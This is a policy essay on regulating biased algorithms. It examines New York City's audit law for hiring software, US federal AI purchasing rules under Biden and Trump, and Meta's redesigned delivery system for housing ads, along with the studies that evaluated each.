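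On this argument, a program that rejects capable women is a bad product. An employer who replaces it can hire good people whom others have overlooked, and published audits could help by showing which programs reject them. A little direct evidence for Becker's view also comes from New York City. The sociologist Devah Pager reported in 2016 that employers who had discriminated against Black applicants in an earlier field experiment were less likely than the others to be in business six years later. Discrimination may not have caused the failures, since badly run companies may both discriminate more and fail more often. Even if it did, six years is a long time for applicants to wait for the market to penalize discrimination.

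Becker's mechanism also depends on competitors making different decisions. If most employers in an industry buy the same program, they will all reject the same women, and no competitor will be left to profit from the mistake by hiring them. Customers can also weaken the mechanism. Becker recognized that they may be prejudiced, in which case an employer who caters to their prejudices can make more money than one who does not.

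A more serious difficulty is that some discrimination is profitable even for an unprejudiced employer. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed this idea, known as statistical discrimination, in the early 1970s. An employer rarely knows how well an applicant will perform, so it may judge the applicant by their group's average.

Suppose training a new worker costs $10,000, which the employer loses if the worker leaves within a year. In the employer's records, 20% of men and 30% of women left that early. The expected loss is $2,000 for a man and $3,000 for a woman, so if the employer knows nothing else about a male and a female applicant, choosing the man saves $1,000 on average. A competitor who ignores sex will have higher costs. Yet seven in ten women would have stayed, and each of them can lose the job because other women left early.

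Software makes this easier because it is built to find patterns in past records. Even without data on applicants' sex, it can use gaps in their work history instead. The practice can also help make its predictions come true, because women who expect employers to pass them over for jobs with a future have less reason to stay in the jobs they get.

An employer cannot legally treat an individual woman worse because of an average for women, even an accurate one. A Los Angeles agency made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that the average was accurate but still held that the agency had violated Title VII, because the law protects individuals.

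The market and the law should both push an employer to fix a hiring program that is simply wrong about women. But if the program has found an average difference that saves the employer money, fixing it would reduce profit, so competition works against the law. An impact ratio of 0.60 is consistent with either case, and the employer would have to investigate to tell which one it has.

### How many employers published an audit

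In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students received an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

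The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 of all 391 employers had posted both. The students often clicked through more than 15 pages without finding anything, and an ordinary applicant would probably have less success. Some of the documents the students did find were in website footers or lists of frequently asked questions.

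An employer with no audit may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the law does not cover, so these numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether it has broken the law or has no duty under it. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them.

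Some employers were surely right that the law did not cover their software. But coverage under the city's rule depends on how much weight a manager gives to a score, and only the employer knows that. Two companies can use the same program on the same applicants, and one can escape the law by telling its managers to treat the score as one factor among several. Busy managers may then follow the score anyway. One employer published an audit along with a statement that the law did not cover its software.

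For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and others involved with the law. They also read the public comments on the city's draft rules and concluded that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool. Auditors said it was hard to get the data they needed from employers and vendors. Several said clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to publish the audits.

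A careful lawyer may well advise a company to keep its audit private. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that breaks the law every day for a year could owe the city up to $547,500, but it will owe nothing if nobody notices. If it publishes an impact ratio of 0.60 for women, it gives every rejected woman the first piece of evidence she would need for a discrimination lawsuit.

The published audits show signs of this selection. The Cornell study found 13 different audit reports, some posted by more than one employer, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below this four-fifths threshold. The auditors were speaking from memory and stand to gain from a reputation for finding problems, but they had also seen the audits that employers did not publish.

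One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. This is the best evidence that the law changed anyone's behavior. The change removes the software's bias from those jobs, but whether applicants in the city are better off depends on how the people who now read their résumés judge them.

### What the published audits contain

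Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination by software, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

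In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell study's much more favorable figure, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that covers both sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and all fourteen combinations contains 23 ratios, so many audits will contain at least one low ratio even if only a few ratios in every hundred are low. The second study also had a larger and later sample.

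All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit limited to sex would have missed them. This supports the city's decision to require combined categories. Gerchick and colleagues examined each set of comparisons with a low ratio and found that in 41% of these sets, a nonwhite group did less than four-fifths as well as a white group. The others had no clear pattern.

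Even the good ratios are hard to trust, because applicants often do not state their race or sex. 83% of the audits lacked some of this information, and several lacked it for far more applicants than had provided it. In the earlier example, the software selected 30 of 200 women and 50 of 200 men. If another 100 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the software selected none of them, the women's rate would drop from 15% to 10%, and the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.40. If it selected all 100, the women's rate would rise to 43%, well above the men's 25%.

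Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumption is extreme because the missing people will not all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, readers cannot be confident that a reported ratio of 0.90 reflects a true ratio above 0.8.

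Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on, say, five people is unreliable. But this mostly affects Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, and a program could treat them badly for years without any employer having to publish their ratios.

The rule also lets several employers combine their data in one audit. This helps small companies, but opposite disparities can cancel out in the combined figures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. The impact ratio is 0.50 for each job, with women disadvantaged in the first and men in the second. In the combined data, the software has selected 60 men and 60 women, so the ratio is 1.00. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't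 mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. In 62% of the audits they read, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the software had been used for.

An auditor may use test data if the employer does not have enough real data, and about 16% of the reports were based on test data. In some cases, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so all groups would score about equally however biased the real software was. These audits provided no evidence about the software, but they let the employer publish a table of impact ratios.

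Much of this follows from how little the city specified. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule lets auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can choose among auditors, so an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose work to others. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

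Some of these faults would be easy to correct. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public agency, which would post them all in one place and format. They also want employers to keep old audits online, because some had replaced last year's results with this year's at the same web address. Buyers could then at least compare products. A minimum impact ratio, which Wright and colleagues suggest, would be a much bigger change. The law would then limit results directly instead of just informing the market, and the limit would also apply to employers who have a good reason for a gap. The city could soften it by requiring employers with a ratio below 0.8 to justify the gap or stop using the software.

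### Enforcement and the law in late 2026

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law when they published their study in 2025. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but people were unlikely to complain about software they had not been told about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

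To check the agency's work, the state Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies that the agency had reviewed. They identified 17 possible violations, while the agency had identified one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 information line, that most of these calls never reached the agency, and that the agency agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits of hiring software and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the city's agreement suggests that the criticism was fair.

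The 17 possible violations show that a determined inspector can find some offenders from the outside. But in a newsletter that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the Comptroller's office said that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not reveal that they used AI. To catch these employers, the agency would have to go beyond reading websites and demand internal records about how managers use the scores.

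The agency is now better able to do that. Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research division for investigations that depend on data. It lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October on a speech in which Levine stressed enforcing existing laws.

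Local Law 144 still requires a yearly audit and still sets no minimum impact ratio. More enforcement should lead employers to publish more audits, and perhaps more honest ones. But an employer whose software selects women at 60% of the rate for men can still comply by publishing that figure.

The threat of federal enforcement behind the theory has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in June 2026 federal officials argued in a memo that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still bring these claims themselves. New York City's human rights law also forbids practices with an unjustified disparate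 impact, and people can sue under it without waiting for a federal agency.

A published impact ratio may be more useful to a rejected woman in court than in the market, so an employer may prefer to risk a fine of $1,500 a day rather than publish it. If the city imposed larger and more certain fines for hiding an audit, more employers would publish, but the woman would still need a discrimination law to use what they published.

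## Markets: United States federal rules for buying AI

New York City hoped that employers would prefer fairer hiring software once they saw the figures, but few had a commercial reason to care. A government can demand more when it buys software. American federal agencies use AI to assess patients, control access to benefits and answer questions from the public, and they buy much of it from private companies. If agencies refuse to buy a product that hasn't been tested for bias, its vendor has to test it or lose the sale. The federal government has set such conditions twice since 2024, each time with a different idea of what makes a product biased.

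### How one customer can change a product

Suppose a vendor of hiring software makes $4 million a year from federal agencies and $16 million from private employers. The agencies announce that they will buy only a version that does not reject women at a higher rate than men without good reason. The vendor spends $1 million to build it and keep the federal sales. Keeping the old version as well would cost another $500,000 a year, because programmers would have to write and test every update twice. If private employers don't mind which version they get, the vendor saves money by selling them all the new one, and people who apply for private jobs benefit from a rule that does not bind those employers.

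But some employers may prefer the old version, perhaps because it predicts slightly better who will stay in a job. If switching them would cost the vendor $2 million in lost sales, the vendor will pay the $500,000 and sell both versions. A purchasing rule therefore spreads best when the required feature does little to make the product worse for other customers.

Features for disabled users are a favorable case for federal purchasing rules to improve the products sold to everyone else. Under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, federal agencies must generally buy software that disabled people can use. A blind employee, for example, needs buttons with text labels that a screen reader can read aloud. Sighted users never notice the labels, so a company that adds them for the government has no reason to remove them for other customers.

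In *The Outsourcing of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor David Rubenstein proposes using this power on AI. Agencies would assess an AI system's risks, including the risk of bias, before buying it, and weigh those risks when awarding the contract. Officials could then compare rival products, which New York's scattered audits do not allow, and vendors would compete for "an ethical edge". Agencies also have a selfish reason to be careful, because if a system discriminates or nobody can explain its decisions, a court may stop them from using it after taxpayers have paid for it.

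Rubenstein's claim that "Awful AI does not sell" is too optimistic, since employers may lose nothing by buying a program that is biased against applicants. That is the best reason for the government to set conditions instead of relying on the market to produce fair software.

### The 2024 rules on unequal results

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, can set such conditions by sending agencies a memo. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that March under President Biden, covered both AI that agencies built and AI they bought. Its strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" systems, whose output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights or their access to such things as housing, credit, work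 or government services.

Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its effect on equity and fairness and mitigate any algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. It also had to notify people harmed by the system's decisions and let people opt out. From December 1, 2024, an agency that had not met the requirements had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver. Even very simple programs counted as AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a score that the Department of Veterans Affairs calculates for its patients with an ordinary statistical formula.

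A second memo, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), turned these duties into contract terms. Agencies were supposed to make vendors identify potential biases and ways to reduce them. For systems that affected rights or safety, agencies had to consider requiring performance figures for separate demographic groups. Where appropriate, contracts also had to require vendors to hand over their test results for algorithmic discrimination. When agencies ran their own tests, they were to use data the vendor could not see, as far as practicable, so that the vendor could not tune the product to the test. Vendors of face recognition were to submit it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology where practicable.

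Phrases like "where appropriate" gave agencies a lot of discretion, and OMB set no minimum impact ratio. But the memos went further than New York's law, because they required a federal agency that found discrimination to address it.

The purchasing memo had little time to work. Contracts for systems affecting rights or safety had to comply by December 1, 2024. For most other AI, the memo applied to contracts that agencies put out to bid from March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced the memo eleven days later. Lawyers had predicted in Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance on Acquisition of AI in the Federal Government* that it would influence industry standards. It might have, but vendors could hardly redesign their products in a few months, and after the November 2024 election they had good reason to wait.

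### What the new administration kept

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and three days later told OMB to revise both memos. OMB issued the replacements on April 3, 2025. Friedler and Selbst compared the old and new memos on agencies' use of AI and found a surprising amount of continuity. Friedler had contributed to the Biden memo and may be inclined to see its influence, but the texts support the finding.

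OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merges systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety into one category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems before using them, monitor them afterward, and stop using any that do not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. Agencies must also write an impact assessment that covers potential effects on civil rights and any plans to reduce "unlawful discrimination".

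The new memo no longer mentions equity, and it drops the duties to notify people harmed by a decision and to let them opt out. It also removes software that predicts students' progress or detects cheating from the list of uses presumed to need safeguards. Friedler and Selbst note that the memo is about a third shorter than the old one, so it is hard to tell which cuts reflect policy and which were made for brevity. People harmed by a decision can often still appeal to a human, but without notice they may not know they have a reason to.

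OMB also replaced the purchasing memo with *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), available in the AGORA policy database. The new memo briefly mentions risks to civil rights among several that agencies should reduce "as appropriate". Contracts for high-impact systems must still let the agency test the product. But the new memo omits the list of information that agencies were previously supposed to consider demanding from vendors, which included figures for demographic groups. Agencies can still ask for those figures.

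### "Unbiased" in a different sense

In July 2025 Trump added a condition for federal purchases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, calls for models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, calls for models not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. The order defines DEI to include the distortion of facts about race or sex, and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures.

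In the 2024 memos, bias meant that a system treated groups of people differently, but in the 2025 order it means that a model gives its user slanted answers. A model can have either fault without the other, so a test for one will not detect the other. For example, a model might give balanced answers about affirmative action but rank résumés with women's names lower, or give politically slanted answers but rank résumés fairly.

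The order counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so it does not permit a biased résumé ranker, but it also does not require anyone to test résumé rankers for bias. It might make a vendor hesitate to describe a correction as a remedy for unconscious bias. It does not cover the many programs that score people without generating language, such as the formula for veterans' health.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set the contract terms in December. They apply to any language model an agency buys, except for national security systems. The agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, user guides, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. It may also ask for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, or for the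 results of political bias tests, such as those that compare answers to paired prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the July order, charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Neither document specifies how neutral a model has to be, so these penalties may be less severe than they sound. The order also tells OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions, specifications or evaluations. A vendor that discloses a slant may therefore comply, much as an employer in New York complies by publishing a poor impact ratio.

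### Did vendors change what they sell?

Trump hoped the order would reach beyond federal contracts. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged all American companies to join the government in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. Some had already moved in that direction. Google's Gemini had produced the historical pictures, and after public ridicule Google stopped it from generating images of people in February 2024, seventeen months before the order. Meta announced in April 2025 that it was trying to correct a leftward lean in its models.

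After the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in the fall of 2025. Anthropic's test uses paired prompts from opposing political viewpoints, a method like the one OMB later suggested. The order may have encouraged this work, but the timing is weak evidence that it did, because Anthropic had been training its models to be evenhanded since 2024 and both companies sell to customers of every political persuasion.

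The government has also been slow to act on its threat. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) describes how a coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, warned OMB that xAI's model Grok violated the order. Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. In March 2026 agencies were still using it widely. OMB requires agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and users' complaints about biased answers usually go to the vendor. xAI had acknowledged political bias in its documentation for Grok 4, but its documentation for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

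Low prices also weaken the threat of losing a contract, because the vendor would lose almost no revenue. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and that OpenAI charged a dollar. A vendor might still care a good deal about losing millions of government users and the chance to charge more later.

A language model is also unusually easy to sell in two versions, because the vendor can give federal users different hidden instructions at very little cost and leave everyone else's model alone. Retraining the model to rank men and women fairly would be more expensive to do twice, so the vendor would have more reason to sell the retrained model to everyone. Hickok notes that the public cannot see which versions companies have supplied to the government, so outsiders cannot easily check what a vendor has done.

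### Buying a policy along with the software

Secrecy of this kind is an old problem in public purchasing. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) warn that an agency that buys a machine-learning system also buys the policy choices in its design, often without knowing what they are. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Wisconsin judges consulted it in sentencing, and one offender, Eric Loomis, challenged its use. The state explained that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex, but the courts could not determine how sex affected the score. Men reoffend more often than women, so the choice of comparison group can change a man's score. The evidence suggests that Wisconsin left that choice to the vendor.

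Other governments knew just as little. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how anyone would judge its success.

Public purchasing rules help explain this. They are meant to get a good price and treat bidders fairly, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. When an agency makes policy openly, it generally has to give reasons and hear from the public, but purchases are largely exempt from these requirements. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy, with expert advice, impact assessments and public participation. They also want systems to reveal the values built into them, so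 that officials can question those values later.

This warning is compatible with Rubenstein's proposal, since he too wants agencies to treat purchasing as policymaking. It applies especially to the 2025 order, under which someone has to decide which disputed claims a neutral model should present as fact. The vendor decides if the agency accepts whatever the vendor discloses, but if the agency objects, an official decides during contract talks closed to the public. The 2024 memos also left individual purchases to officials, although OMB had at least invited public comment on a draft of the first memo.

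### Are direct duties more durable?

Purchasing rules are quick to make and to revoke. OMB issued its guidance less than five months after Trump's order, and Congress did not have to vote. Biden's first memo lasted barely a year.

Neither administration gave the people affected a right to enforce these rules in court. A footnote to the April 2025 memo states that the memo creates no rights for the public, and the July order, like Biden's order on AI, disclaims any enforceable right. A woman who applies for a federal job therefore cannot sue the agency for skipping a required test, though she can sue for discrimination under Title VII, which covers federal agencies as employers.

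Parts of Biden's policy survived, which Friedler and Selbst attribute partly to statutes of 2020 and 2022. These required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, including on reducing bias. A president could have the guidance rewritten, but the law still required OMB to issue it.

Direct duties are not always safer. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate against their workers. The order stood for almost sixty years, until Trump revoked it on his second day back in office. Title VII imposes a similar duty by statute, so workers can still sue under it, even for disparate impact, where the administration has largely stopped enforcing it.

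Congress can give a purchasing rule the same protection. Section 508 has outlasted every change of administration since 1998, and it lets disabled people sue agencies. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a blind FBI employee to sue over software that did not work with his screen reader. The government's own review that year found agencies' compliance well below expectations, but the employee could sue whether or not the White House cared about accessibility. Someone harmed by biased software that an agency bought without testing could do the same only if Congress passed a similar law.

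## Architecture: the redesign of Meta's housing advertisements

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in advertisements as well as in sales and rentals, and both the government and injured people can sue under it. In 2022 the Justice Department used the act to make Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, redesign the software that chooses who sees a housing ad. The redesign regulated through architecture, because people cannot respond to an ad that the software never delivers to them.

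### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook picks an audience, such as every adult in a city, and a budget that will reach only some of them, and Facebook chooses which ones. Whenever there is room to show an ad to someone in the audience, Facebook holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. It considers each advertiser's bid and its own estimate of how likely the person is to respond. The landlord's ad may therefore reach mostly people of one race or sex even if the landlord excludes nobody.

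Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out whether this happened. They first ran identical ads, targeted at the same audience, with different daily budgets. The people reached were over 55% male for the ads with the lowest budgets and under 45% male for those with the highest. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions.

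The content of an ad mattered much more. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women, although the researchers had given both ads the same target audience and budget. Most of the difference came from the picture. To test whether Facebook was just learning from early viewers' clicks, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image was still in the file. The researchers targeted these ads at all American users. The audience was about 60% men when the hidden pictures were chosen to appeal to men, and about 45% men when they were chosen to appeal to women. Users couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images itself.

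Race was harder to study because Facebook does not report it to advertisers. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build audiences with only Black voters in some parts of the state and only white voters in others. Facebook reported where it had shown each ad, which revealed the viewers' race. The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of jobs, with five pictures for each. The audience that saw the lumber ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience that saw the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so competition from other advertisers does not explain the difference.

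For the housing ads, the researchers varied whether the property was for rent or for sale, and whether it looked cheap or luxurious. They ran each ad twice and swapped the regions the second time, in case people in one city liked luxury rentals more. The audience was an estimated 27% white for an ad for luxury rentals and 49% white for an ad for cheap houses. The audiences differed little by sex.

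Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions from this about housing ads in general, because they wrote the ads themselves. They also don't claim that every skew is wrong. The audience was 80% white for their ad for country music albums and 13% white for their hip-hop ad, which may only reflect taste. But someone who never sees an ad for an apartment may lose the chance to rent it, and won't know that Facebook showed the ad to other people.

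The experiments also changed the question of who was responsible. Until then, critics had mostly attacked the options that let advertisers exclude people. In 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and in March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and agreed to remove many such options. Ali and colleagues point out that removing options does not address delivery. It may even make delivery matter more, since advertisers who must choose broad audiences leave more of the selection to Facebook.

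Facebook had also argued that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish, covered its ad business. It reasoned that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". That claim is hard to maintain if two ads with identical instructions from advertisers reach very different people.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

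In March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of discrimination. The department had opened the case itself, so no apartment hunter had to discover the problem first. The company replied that the department had "no evidence" against Facebook's ad delivery system, and Ali and colleagues published their results less than a week after the accusation. Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, so the Justice Department took it over and sued on June 21, 2022.

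The suit challenged three practices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022). Meta let landlords select or exclude users by protected characteristics. It offered a tool, called Lookalike Audience and later Special Ad Audience, that found users who resembled a landlord's existing customers. Its delivery software relied partly on race, sex and national origin to predict who would respond to an ad. The department alleged disparate treatment, because Meta had designed its algorithms to use these characteristics, and disparate impact, because of the algorithms' results. The suit was the department's first challenge to an algorithm under the Fair Housing Act.

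The two sides had already agreed to settle, and the court approved the agreement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no judge decided whether skewed delivery breaks the law. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the act allowed and roughly the revenue Meta took in every 30 seconds that year. A fine that small could hardly have persuaded the company to redesign its advertising system.

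The settlement's other terms had more force. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing by the end of 2022 and build a new delivery system that reduced differences by race and sex in who received the ads. If the Justice Department found the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the case would go to court. Meta could no longer offer housing advertisers any targeting option related to a protected characteristic, and the department had thirty days to object to each new option. Meta also had to keep active housing ads in a public library and tell users about it, so they could look for ads they had not been shown.

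Meta had already tried an easier fix under the 2019 settlement, which changed what advertisers and the software could use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit that examined Lookalike Audience and its replacement and found that demographic bias persisted despite these changes. The second settlement therefore also set a target for results.

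### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta calls the new system the Variance Reduction System. It applies to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing, and Meta also looks for housing ads that lack the label.

The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who matches the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who saw 600 counts twice as much as someone who saw 300. Suppose that, after this weighting, white users make up 40% of the eligible audience for an apartment ad, Black users 30%, Hispanic users 20% and everyone else 10%.

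Once the ad is running, Meta counts its impressions, or the times it appears on someone's screen. Suppose that 52% go to white users, 22% to Black users, 17% to Hispanic users and 9% to everyone else. These shares differ from the eligible audience by 12, 8, 3 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 24. This total counts each misplaced impression twice, as an extra for one group and a missing one for another, so it is halved to 12. The result, called the variance in the settlement, is the percentage of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. (This is different from variance in statistics.) Meta calculates a separate variance for the split between men and women.

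The system changes the advertiser's bids to reduce a gap of 12%. Meta's auction multiplies the bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Suppose the landlord bids $10, a user has a 1% chance of responding and the ad's quality score is 0.02. The total is 0.12, and the ad loses to a competing ad with a total of 0.13. If the system raises the bid to $12, the total becomes 0.14 and the landlord wins. The system can also lower bids for users whose group is getting too many impressions. It periodically measures the gap again and readjusts the bids.

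The part of the software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest gap and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. The summary must still contain information correlated with race and sex, or the system could not move impressions from one group to another.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not record their race, so it estimates race from surname and area of residence. If census data suggest that at least half the people in an area with a particular surname are Hispanic, the system counts users there with that surname as Hispanic. Meta also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work backward from them to an individual.

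### Targets and results

The settlement required Meta to limit the gap for only a share of its housing ads. In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share with a gap of no more than 10%, and lower targets for the share with a gap of no more than 5%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. They covered only ads with at least 300 impressions, and were slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000.

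The two sides chose the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer. Every four months Meta sent it the figures for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the gaps. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced in July that the company had met its first targets. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta exceeded all the final targets. The table gives the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

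| Size of gap | First target, April 2023 | Final target, from December 2023 | Result, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's percentages matched Meta's exactly, but both were calculated from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match mainly confirms that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse also generated 10 million hypothetical combinations of surnames and areas and checked that Meta's method classified them correctly. When it recounted the real results, treating every ad with doubtful data as a failure, race coverage at the 10% level fell only from 85.5% to 85.3%. But Guidehouse did not have data on individual users and did not buy test ads, so it could not easily tell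 whether Meta's totals were right. The settlement entitled the reviewer to any information it needed to verify compliance, which might have supported a more demanding inspection.

### An outside test

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit, had called for fully independent audits of the system in 2023. Imana and colleagues carried one out with the tools available to any advertiser. They ran two copies of each ad for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per copy, and labeled one as a housing ad so that only that copy would get the adjustments. Because Meta forbids advertisers to run real housing ads without the label, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service instead. They tested each ad with three audiences, once for race and once for sex, which made 36 pairs.

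The system worked as the settlement intended. In all 18 tests for race, the adjustments reduced the gap from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The sex gap was below 5% in 15 of its 18 tests even without the adjustments.

One part of this calculation is slightly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average results of the adjusted ads, and then compared those same ads with the estimate. But a separate check supports the estimate, since Black users made up 42% of the average audience for the adjusted ads and about 43% of the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts.

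The adjusted ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. An apartment ad that would have reached 1,000 people for $20 might now reach about 900. The clearest evidence of who lost came from ads for the hair product. The unadjusted version went disproportionately to Black users and women, and in four of the six tests the adjusted version reached fewer people in both groups being compared. Philosophers call this "leveling down," which means making people more equal by taking from those who have more without giving anything to those who have less.

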